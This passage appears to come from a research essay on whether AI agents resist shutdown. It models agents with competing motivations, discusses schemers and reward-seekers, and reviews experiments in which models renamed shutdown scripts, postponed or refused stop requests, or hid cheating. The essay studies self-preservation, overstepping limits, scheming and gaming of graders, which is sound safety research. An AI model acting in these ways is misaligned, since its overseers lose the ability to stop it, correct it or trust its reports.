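Now suppose that the agent doesn't add the scores, and one component decides alone each time it encounters the button. The task component does so with a probability of 5%, and the deference component otherwise. The chance that the agent tries to block the button at least once in 20 independent encounters is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A weighted-sum agent that gives its task component a 5% weight would choose Prevent only if the task were worth more than 475. In an agent that switches between components, the task component has the same average influence but sometimes acts unopposed. To keep the chance of any attempt to prevent shutdown in 20 encounters below 5%, the designers would have to let the task component act alone in no more than about one encounter in 390.

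These figures hold only if the encounters are independent, and they may not be. If the task component is active whenever a stop message arrives in a log file, and all 20 messages arrive in the same way, the agent either resists every time or never does. The chance of at least one attempt could then be as low as 5%, but if a company runs many copies of the agent, they might all resist at once.

The First Theorem can apply to any encounter in which the task component acts alone, even though it doesn't apply to the other 95% of encounters.

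The agent's beliefs about its situation might determine which component is active. Redwood Research's essay describes an AI whose concern with performing well is proportional to the probability it assigns to being in training. Suppose the weight of this concern is 9 times that probability, and the AI's other motivations have a combined weight of 1. If the AI is 90% sure that it is in training, performing well outweighs everything else by 8.1 to 1. If it thinks the probability is 5%, the other motivations outweigh performing well by 1 to 0.45. The developers would see one component dominate throughout training and another after release. That might be good if the other motivations are decent.

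There is some reason to expect training to remove this kind of switching. An AI that drops its training behaviour whenever it thinks it is outside training will sometimes be wrong and lose reward, so training should favour one that always behaves as though it were in training. But Redwood Research points out that this pressure could be weak if, during training, the AI is never as confident that it is outside training as it will be once people use it.

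### Control over a long task

A few seconds of control are enough to delete a file, but disabling a shutdown button may take longer. Suppose disabling the button takes the office agent five steps, and the deference component abandons the plan if it controls any of them. If the task component has an independent 50% chance of controlling each step, the agent completes the plan 3% of the time. With an 88% chance at each step, it completes the plan 53% of the time. If whichever component controls the first step keeps control for the rest, these figures rise to 50% and 88%.

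Frequent switching between components therefore protects an operator more against long plans than against single irreversible acts. The protection also disappears if the agent can commit itself to a plan early. If a task component controls the agent just long enough to start a script, the script can carry out the remaining steps even if the deferential component controls the agent by then.

A component that stays in control can also accept a loss now for many later gains. Suppose the task is worth 10 a day for 30 days, and a press today would end all of it. Keeping the button unpressed is then worth 300, and if the system maximizes a weighted sum, a task weight of 8% is enough to make it choose Prevent. Thornley notes that a patient agent may also overcome an aversion to manipulation for the sake of later gains.

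The balance between components may also shift during a task even if their weights stay the same. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that wants to influence what happens in deployment. Once deployed, it can do little more to achieve this in the near term, so a small concern for influence in the more distant future could guide more of its decisions.

### The behavioral selection model

To predict which components will have this kind of control, we need to know how training strengthens them. Redwood Research's behavioral selection model starts from cognitive patterns, which are recurring ways of deciding what to do, such as a goal or a rule of thumb. A pattern influences how the AI acts in training, those actions affect its reward, and the reward affects which patterns training strengthens or weakens. Developers select among patterns again when they choose which model to release.

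According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later essay on the idea, we should ask which patterns act in ways that most cause their own selection. There are three main kinds:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal and seek selection as a means of achieving it.
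- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations that together produce well-rewarded behaviour, such as flattering users and making software tests pass.

In training, all three would make the office agent stop when told to, provided that stopping earned the most reward. After training, a fitness-seeker might stop only if it expected someone to grade its response, and a schemer might comply until it could safely refuse. A kludge would probably stop when a message resembled the ones it learned from. It might fail to stop in an unfamiliar situation, but according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, it is unlikely to pursue a very unfamiliar strategy competently.

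We can't predict from behaviour in training alone whether one motivation will dominate, because that also depends on what else makes a motivation easy to learn. Redwood Research argues that a single goal has an advantage because it applies in every context, so training can strengthen it in all of them. A schemer has the same advantage, but it also has to remember that it wants to be selected only as a means to another goal. If this extra reasoning never affects what it does in training, the reasoning may fade and leave a fitness-seeker, which wants to be selected for its own sake.

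One general goal isn't necessarily simpler than many narrow ones. An agent that wants to do well on a programming test still has to learn how to write the program. If it has to learn the same skills with either kind of goal, the general goal may not make the agent much simpler.

### One general pattern or many local ones

*Physics of RL* (2026) explores this question with a toy model. In each training environment, the agent either reasons about how to get reward, with probability p, or relies on skills specific to that environment. If these approaches earn average rewards of s and l, the agent's expected reward is

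ps + (1 − p)l

Training makes reward-seeking more likely when s is greater than l. It also improves each approach faster the more often the agent uses that approach. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the main approach if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves quickly enough to catch up. Otherwise, the local skills may become good enough that there is no reason to replace them.

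Training in more environments can change the result. Suppose reward-seeking learned in one environment also helps in others, while local skills help only where the agent learned them. Each new environment then reinforces reward-seeking further, but the agent has to learn new local skills from scratch. *Physics of RL* uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the higher this number is, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

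The toy model therefore predicts a mixture of local patterns after narrow training, and one general pattern after sufficiently varied training if that pattern transfers well. This is close to LawrenceC's argument that broad training should favour agents that pursue reward over agents that pursue stand-ins for it. But the prediction depends heavily on what transfers. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at doing a task one way doesn't help the agent do it the other way. One reader objected that the model leaves out how hard each skill is to learn, and pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. A general tendency to follow instructions might also transfer well, so varied training could favour deference.

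Which pattern prevails can also depend on where training starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) studies patterns that earn exactly the same reward for different reasons. Training strengthens a pattern in proportion to how often the agent uses it and how much better than average it performs. If two patterns perform equally well, the more common one receives larger updates, becomes more common still, and eventually dominates.

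Suppose the office agent starts with a 90% chance of using a pattern that always fails, a 6% chance of acting from obedience and a 4% chance of acting from a desire to look obedient. The last two always succeed. Under Geodesic's equations, by the time the agent succeeds 99% of the time, it is about 12 times as likely to act from obedience as from a desire to look obedient. If the 6% and 4% chances were swapped, the desire to look obedient would have the same lead, and the agent's rewards throughout training would be identical.

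Chance can also matter, because real training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, agents that started with two equally likely patterns sometimes ended up strongly favouring one of them because of a few early samples.

A head start is less useful if another pattern gets more reward. Geodesic considers an agent that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at first, the agent learns to work honestly, but with enough further training it learns to cheat. So even a large lead for obedience may not last if the reward function sometimes rewards disobedience more.

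The model can also leave several motivations in place. Geodesic suggests that an AI may be in a "motivational superposition", where several drives contribute to an action but none is the reason for it. The equations describe this as linear pooling, so if a pattern that resists shutdown has a 5% share, the agent resists 5% of the time. Geodesic stresses that these are toy models and don't prove that large language models behave this way.

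### A measured shift towards the grader

Some evidence suggests that one pattern can gain influence during the training of a real model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. It examined how far the model did what it believed its grader would reward when someone else wanted the opposite.

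They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If the first copy then used the style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. This design helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

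The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

We would expect this if reinforcement learning strengthened one general pattern. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by its effect on behaviour, so their measure doesn't distinguish an AI that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The experiment also didn't involve shutdown. An AI dominated by reward-seeking might shut down whenever it believed its grader rewarded compliance, and resist when it believed the grader cared only about finished work.

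Other researchers have struggled to determine what causes such behaviour. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasons about what its testers want it to think, at such length that the reasoning supports almost any interpretation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the misalignment of present systems "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. That description fits a mixture of patterns, with one gaining influence, better than it fits complete dominance by one pattern.

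The behavioral selection model also leaves out influences that could matter more than those it includes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that an AI's own reflection might be the main cause of its motivations. It also predicts that motivations will change in deployment, especially if AIs can remember more, communicate with other copies of themselves and control what they learn.

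### Control over later training

A component with too little weight to make the agent interfere with the shutdown button today might still influence which components are active tomorrow. Suppose the office agent from the worked example has a task weight of 50%, so it leaves the button alone. The agent could write a note to its future self that raises the task weight to 75%, which is above the threshold of 5/7. The task component's expected score tomorrow would then be 9 instead of 5.

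Whether the agent writes the note depends on whether the deference component counts tomorrow's manipulation of the button. If it assigns −10 to tomorrow's manipulation as well as today's, the note scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, and the agent doesn't write it. If it evaluates only what the agent does to the button today, the note scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the agent writes it. Unlike a contract between subagents, this change gives the deference component nothing in return.

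Redwood Research suggests a general reason why long-term goals may prevail when an AI reflects on its motivations. A long-term goal gives the AI a reason to preserve that goal for the future, while a goal such as getting a high reward immediately gives it little reason to do so. But Redwood Research adds that an AI might also have inhibitions against becoming misaligned, which would give it a reason to resist the change.

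Training might remove a component before the AI can act to protect it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* compares an AI that wants reward only in its current training episode with one that wants reward across many episodes. Suppose an AI cheats on a task, and a separate episode then rewards it for confessing. The AI that cares about many episodes has a reason to hide the cheating, so that its developers don't stop it from working in future. But hiding it lowers the AI's reward in the confession episode. Training could then narrow the AI's concern to the current episode, or it could teach the AI to confess for now so that its wider goal survives.

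An AI can protect its goal in this way only if it understands how training would change it, plans around the change and carries out the plan. According to the essay, near-future systems probably won't do this very well. The essay also argues that a small change to the weights might turn a desire for reward across episodes into a desire for reward in the current one, because the two are so similar. Among these kinds of reward-seekers, it tentatively assigns a probability of 55% to AIs that care only about the current episode, 25% to those that care about later episodes and protect this goal, and 20% to those that care about later episodes but don't protect it.

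An AI that cares only about the current episode loses nothing if its developers decide not to use it again, but it might still resist a shutdown that would interrupt the episode and reduce its reward. An AI that wants reward across many episodes has a reason to avoid being permanently withdrawn, and it might obey every stop message in training so that its developers keep using it.

### When deference dominates

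A deference component could also gain lasting control and restrain the others. But if the components are combined in a weighted sum, a valuable enough task can still outweigh deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids this by giving absolute priority to obeying commands and keeping the off switch working, much like the earlier design that puts shutdown instructions ahead of the task. No value of V would then make the agent choose Prevent.

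An absolute priority can be too strong if its aim is badly chosen. An agent that put maximizing the chance that its shutdown button works above everything else might spend all day testing the button, as long as each test made a failure slightly less likely. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. An agent could leave its button alone and still do a bad job, or do harm that its operator fails to stop.

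It also matters what the dominant component values. The obedience component in an earlier example favored Prevent because the agent had to stay on to follow future instructions, so giving that component more weight would strengthen the agent's preference for blocking the button. The component in the worked example restrains the agent because it assigns negative value to manipulation itself, regardless of the consequences.

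Some forms of deference may also weaken as the agent learns. An agent that defers because it thinks people know more about what it should do will defer only to the extent that it is uncertain and trusts their judgement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews several ways this deference can fail. The agent may become overconfident or conclude that the person at the switch is irrational. It might also disable the switch, find the same information elsewhere, and only then decide whether to stop.

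However, training could strengthen deference for reasons that don't depend on such uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges an argument, which it credits to Christiano, that rewarding deference and penalizing shutdown avoidance might make corrigibility a stable result of training. The behavioral selection model gives this some support. If every kind of task includes stop messages and obeying them always earns the most reward, varied training could favour obedience because it is a general pattern. But a desire to look obedient would earn the same reward, so the outcome could depend on which motivation was more common at the start of training.

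Dominant deference would make mistakes in the agent's other motivations less dangerous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, not one whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the extreme, and that this leaves more room for error in its other values. The office agent could care far too much about reports and still be easy to stop if that concern affected only how it worked between stop messages.

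It is hard to check that deference will still dominate when resistance could succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that this is easier if the AI isn't trying to hide how it would behave, because researchers can then study similar changes of situation where mistakes are harmless. For example, they could give the office agent simulated reports worth 10, 100 and 1,000 and see whether it starts to interfere with the button. Interference should begin at some value if deference merely has a large weight, but not if it has absolute priority. However, no finite set of tests could rule out interference at values above the highest one tried.

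## What do experiments on trained networks show about their motivations?

Some researchers have looked inside trained networks for motivations and tried to change what they found. Others have asked language models to choose between outcomes, measured whether their mistakes point in a consistent direction, or told them to stop halfway through a task. The results support different descriptions of the networks' motivations, and in most cases a simple misunderstanding could explain at least part of the results.

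### Two goals in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network from Turner's cheese example, which has 3.5 million weights and receives each maze as a small image. In training, the cheese was placed within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved it to other parts of the maze and observed which path the network took where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split.

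The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues fitted a formula based on three distances, and it correctly predicted 82.4% of the outcomes in mazes they had not used to fit it. One of these distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the network's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps between them.

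This favours contextual values. An agent with fixed values for the cheese and the corner might care how far it had to walk, but it would have no reason to care whether the cheese was just behind a wall. Seeing cheese nearby seems to make the agent pursue it. However, an agent with fixed values might behave similarly if it often failed to notice distant cheese.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through its computation, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 numbers. In eleven of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the network's behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced their numbers with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

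Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made it much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the top right corner made it more likely to go there, and making both changes at once had both effects. A description with two components predicts that researchers could change each one separately. But adding the cheese difference had no effect, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make the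 network avoid the corner. The description doesn't obviously predict either of these results.

It is also unclear whether these edits changed the network's motivations or only its perception. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If someone changes the address in a taxi driver's satnav, she will drive somewhere else, but her motives will be the same. The experiments are stronger evidence that the network's behaviour depends on separate representations of the cheese and the corner than that it has two separate desires. The network also had no off switch, so the experiments provide no evidence about shutdown.

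### Evidence for a single ranking

Researchers can ask language models directly what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, which gave them a probability that the model would choose x over y. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best fit the choices:

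P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the difference into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each of them half the time. If the expression in brackets is 1, it should choose x 84% of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. For the largest, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict its utilities, more accurately in larger models, but this doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose.

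If these results are right, the largest models come close to satisfying Transitivity, which all three of Thornley's theorems assume. The evidence for Completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues count a model's preferences as more complete when it chooses more confidently and consistently. But they told the models to answer only "A" or "B", so a model with a preferential gap had no way to express it. Finding gaps would require the test of small improvements described earlier.

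Questions with two options also can't show whether a preference depends on what else is available, so they don't test Option Set Independence. The closest thing to a test was a set of open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. Some of their other answers may reflect preferences that changed because more options were available, but those answers could also be noise.

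What the models prefer matters for the power-seeking argument. Models of every size had a moderate tendency to favour outcomes that gave an AI power without force. Larger models, with some exceptions, disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. This fits Thorstad's view that an agent's other values can count against seizing power.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which they had come to reject something they now strongly preferred. The researchers call this declining corrigibility, but add that it doesn't show that the models actively resist having their preferences changed. There is also a benign explanation. A model that strongly prefers curing a disease to spreading it has good reason to oppose a future in which it prefers spreading it, and it might still shut down when told to.

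### Evidence against a single ranking

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that preferences over a fixed list tell us little unless they extend to new cases. They took 100 statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote six variations of each, giving seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. A model then chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. If it would rather fund 100 scholarships than plant a forest, it should be at least as willing to choose 200 scholarships over the forest.

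For each statement and alternative, Ajayi and colleagues checked whether the model chose the statement at least as often each time the statement improved. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of three related models from OpenAI, passed in 25% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and in 58% when it reasoned. The medium-sized model passed in 54% of cases without reasoning and 74% with it, and the largest in 41% and 59%. Reasoning made more difference than size, and the medium-sized model was more consistent than the largest.

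The test is strict, since a model fails if it chooses a better version 48% of the time and a worse one 50% of the time. Even the lowest score is far above chance, because seven different percentages arranged at random would be in ascending order only 1 time in 5,040. Some failures might also come from preferential gaps. If a model has no preference between the scholarships and the forest, picking the scholarships slightly less often when there are more of them isn't inconsistent.

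Other researchers have confirmed that a single ranking can predict most choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied *Utility Engineering*'s method to seven newer models, and the resulting rankings correctly predicted 94% of choices not used to produce them. But the paper's main claim is that such preferences fail to become incentives, so a ranking may predict a model's answers to questions about its preferences without showing what would motivate it to act.

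High accuracy also doesn't rule out several components. Suppose a model follows one ranking 70% of the time and the opposite ranking 30% of the time. In every comparison, most of its answers will agree with the first ranking, so a single utility function will predict the majority answer perfectly. No amount of data from comparisons like these could distinguish this model from one that follows the first ranking 40% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, because both give the first ranking's answer 70% of the time.

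A model with several rankings that partly agree is easier to detect. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use a rule that holds for any single ranking with independent random noise. Under this rule, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. They tested seven models on questions about which person a runaway car should hit, which joke is funnier, which American city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life.

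The models broke the rule more often than noise could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and the order of the options constant. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which the network draws one of several rankings at random before each choice. If πₖ is the probability of drawing ranking k, θₖ gives each option's score in that ranking and αₖ is the chance of ignoring the scores and guessing, then

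P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × e^θₖ(i) / (e^θₖ(i) + e^θₖ(j))]

This is the linear pooling described earlier, in which one component at a time determines the choice. The table shows the effective number of rankings needed for each network. Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while two rankings with probabilities of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Asterisks mark entries for which the fitting procedure didn't work well.

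| Network | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

I find the last two columns the most revealing. A network whose answers about the half-lives of isotopes require several rankings is more likely to be guessing differently on different occasions than to have several motivations, and it might also be guessing when it answers moral questions. The best candidates for having several values are therefore networks whose answers require only one ranking for facts but more than one for matters of value or taste, such as Gemma 3 12B on moral dilemmas and Gemma 4 31B on jokes.

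The method was reliable for up to four rankings in tests on artificial data, but less so for five. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices broke the consistency rule even though they needed only one ranking, so a mixture of rankings doesn't explain every inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues claim only that networks behave as if they had several rankings.

Models can also be inconsistent about other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a given person would pay for various items. If the answers were consistent, a person who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another would need $20 to make up for getting the second instead of the first. The researchers conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' answers. The inconsistency might only mean that the models estimate prices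 badly.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A network with one wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes have no consistent direction.

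The experiments covered Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors were. Longer tasks are usually harder, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second effect was less clear.

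In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the minimum, but variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. They seemed to learn the right target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

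This is some evidence against describing a network as a utility maximizer throughout a long task. But many of the errors were wrong answers to exam questions, and someone who guesses differently each time may not know the answer. The tasks also had clear, correct targets. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to cause most of its errors as it becomes more capable.

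Their measure can also make deliberate resistance to shutdown look like incoherence. Suppose an agent should never block its shutdown button but does so with probability p each time we repeat a test. If we count blocking as 1 and not blocking as 0, we get

- error: p
- bias²: p²
- variance: p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence: 1 − p

An agent that blocks the button in 5% of runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 95%, even if a component with a clear goal is in control each time it does. Another agent that always blocks the button in one of twenty situations, and never in the other nineteen, also blocks it 5% of the time overall, but its error-incoherence is 0. So researchers could use repeated tests to distinguish an agent that switches between components at random from one whose situation determines which component is active.

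Hägele and colleagues made o4-mini's answers more consistent by averaging up to 32 of them. This is harder for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In Schlatter's experiment, described earlier, an instruction to comply with shutdown nearly eliminated resistance in GPT-5 and o3, but not in Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4's resistance rate fell only from 72% to 67% when the instructions made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2% when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

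Thorstad thinks we shouldn't conclude much about catastrophes from this. The experiment involved only one task, none of the models could do serious harm in it, and only one of the thirteen kept resisting at a high rate after being instructed to comply.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, mainly examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. When it received the third problem, it was also told that its next request would shut it down. The researchers ran each version of the task 1,000 times.

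| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence, and how to allow it | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance warning, and shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

These rates aren't comparable with Schlatter's, because Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance. Much of this was saving results or submitting answers early, but after the advance warning the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it unusable. Google DeepMind also ran the last three versions 500 times each with o3 and o4-mini, and neither model tried to avoid shutdown. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3%.

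The last two rows are evidence against a survival component that is active whenever the model faces shutdown. Such a component should have been most active when the model was about to be wiped, and it should have stayed active after the maths problems were done. A motivation to finish the task explains the results better, because it gives the model no reason to resist once it has submitted its answers. The model's written reasoning also supports this explanation, since it mentioned having to complete the task or avoid losing work every time the model failed to comply after the advance warning.

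Much of the resistance may also have been a misunderstanding. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89% of those with one, the model's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One investigator compared the model's situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game early might assume that the real challenge is to take it without ending the game. A reader thought the warning was clear enough, and argued that if someone tells you to do a maths quiz and let a visitor take your pen, it would be odd to hide the pen.

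Another reader thought ambiguity was the wrong explanation. He thought the model infers that staying on would help with its task, but gives this too little weight to override an explicit instruction. The investigator replied that the results fit this kind of reasoning about a single task, but provide little evidence of a general drive for self-preservation. The reader answered that an AI could be dangerous without a general drive, because in each new session it could work out again that staying on would help, whatever its goal.

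If the reader is right, the power-seeking argument can apply to systems with context-dependent goals, because it can apply separately to the goal in each session and doesn't need one that persists across them. The investigator thought the difference between session goals and persistent ones still mattered, since operators who control an AI's goal in each session can also tell it to put shutdown first. The experiment supports this only for a few models and one kind of task. It doesn't show what would happen if the conflicting goal came from training and operators couldn't rewrite it in a prompt.

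### Interrupting programmers' assistants

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested recent models on more varied and realistic tasks. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one short, and inserted a shutdown request. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or use a tool to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. Issuing another command for its task also counted as non-compliance.

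The recordings came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding assistants. The researchers tested seven models on 50 recordings from each source, using six kinds of request and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set of tests without a trusted operator or a signature. The table shows how often each model failed to stop.

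| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | SWE-chat, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% |
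| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0% | 23.0% | 0% |

The results for Anthropic's Fable 5 are easiest to explain by a single motivation to obey its operator. On Terminal-Bench, it ignored 23% of unsigned requests to stop but none of the signed ones. When Biyani and colleagues hid unsigned requests in files the models had to read, Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Fable 5 seems to have doubted that the unsigned requests came from anyone it should obey. But the signed version also introduced a trusted operator and an explicit option to stop, which may have made the models more compliant for other reasons.

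Doubts about the sender don't explain all of the non-compliance, since 61% of the non-compliant responses in SWE-chat came after the model had successfully checked the signature. The models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed stopping because it had fixed the fault but hadn't submitted its work. This looks like a motivation to finish the task outweighing a motivation to obey. However, in 18% of the non-compliant responses in SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which suggests that it misunderstood the options.

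The timing of the interruption also mattered. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.6% near the beginning of the recordings to 6.1% near the end, where models more often said they had nearly finished. A motivation to finish could become more active as the end approaches, but an agent with fixed values might also think it worth continuing when little work remains. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it became less suspicious of the requests.

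Compliance also depended on the reason given for the shutdown. The models were most likely to comply when the request said that someone had cancelled the task. We would expect this from a model that mainly wants to give the user what they need, because nobody needs a cancelled task. The models complied less often when warned that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it could process), even though the warning also told the agent to stop immediately. Kimi K3 took one of these warnings as a reason to hurry and apply its fix before the budget ran out.

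A low rate in these tests doesn't prove that deference dominates. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. The models also had no goals to defend except those in their prompts and recordings, and the researchers blocked any commands the models issued. The models may have realized they were being tested, especially in the benchmark tasks. Other language models judged how likely each transcript was to be a test, and gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, similar to the judges' average for real conversations.

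### Telling the explanations apart

Several studies found that a change of wording could greatly reduce a model's resistance to shutdown. The new wording might have activated a different value, given a model with one goal more information about what its user wanted, or corrected a misunderstanding of the original request.

Unclear instructions and misunderstanding seem enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Grok 4's results are harder to explain, because it kept resisting after being told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work. It might have thought it was solving a puzzle, or it might have had a motivation to finish so strong that only the most emphatic instruction could outweigh it. None of these experiments establishes that a model has values about shutdown that depend on context, because the changes in wording also changed what the model had reason to believe.

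To separate the explanations, researchers could interrupt the office agent with signed requests. They would independently vary whether the operator has said that stopping takes priority over the report and a detail that should make no difference, such as whether the request appears in a chat window or a log file. Before the agent responds, they would copy the conversation and, in the copy, ask the agent who sent the request, what it means and what the operator wants done with the unfinished report. Asking in a copy keeps the questions from influencing the agent's response in the original conversation. The researchers would repeat each version a hundred times.

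| Result | Misunderstanding | One goal, unclear orders | Contextual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy misreads the request | The agent often resists | The agent may resist | The agent may resist |
| The copy reads it correctly, but the operator hasn't set a priority | The agent rarely resists | The agent may resist, equally often in the chat and the log | The agent resists more in one place than in the other |
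| The copy reads it correctly and knows that stopping comes first | The agent rarely resists | The agent rarely resists | The agent still resists more in one place than in the other |

The last row is the most informative. If the agent knows that a signed request in a log file comes from its operator, and that the operator wants it to stop, but it still obeys only requests in the chat window, then neither confusion nor uncertainty about the operator's wishes explains its behavior.

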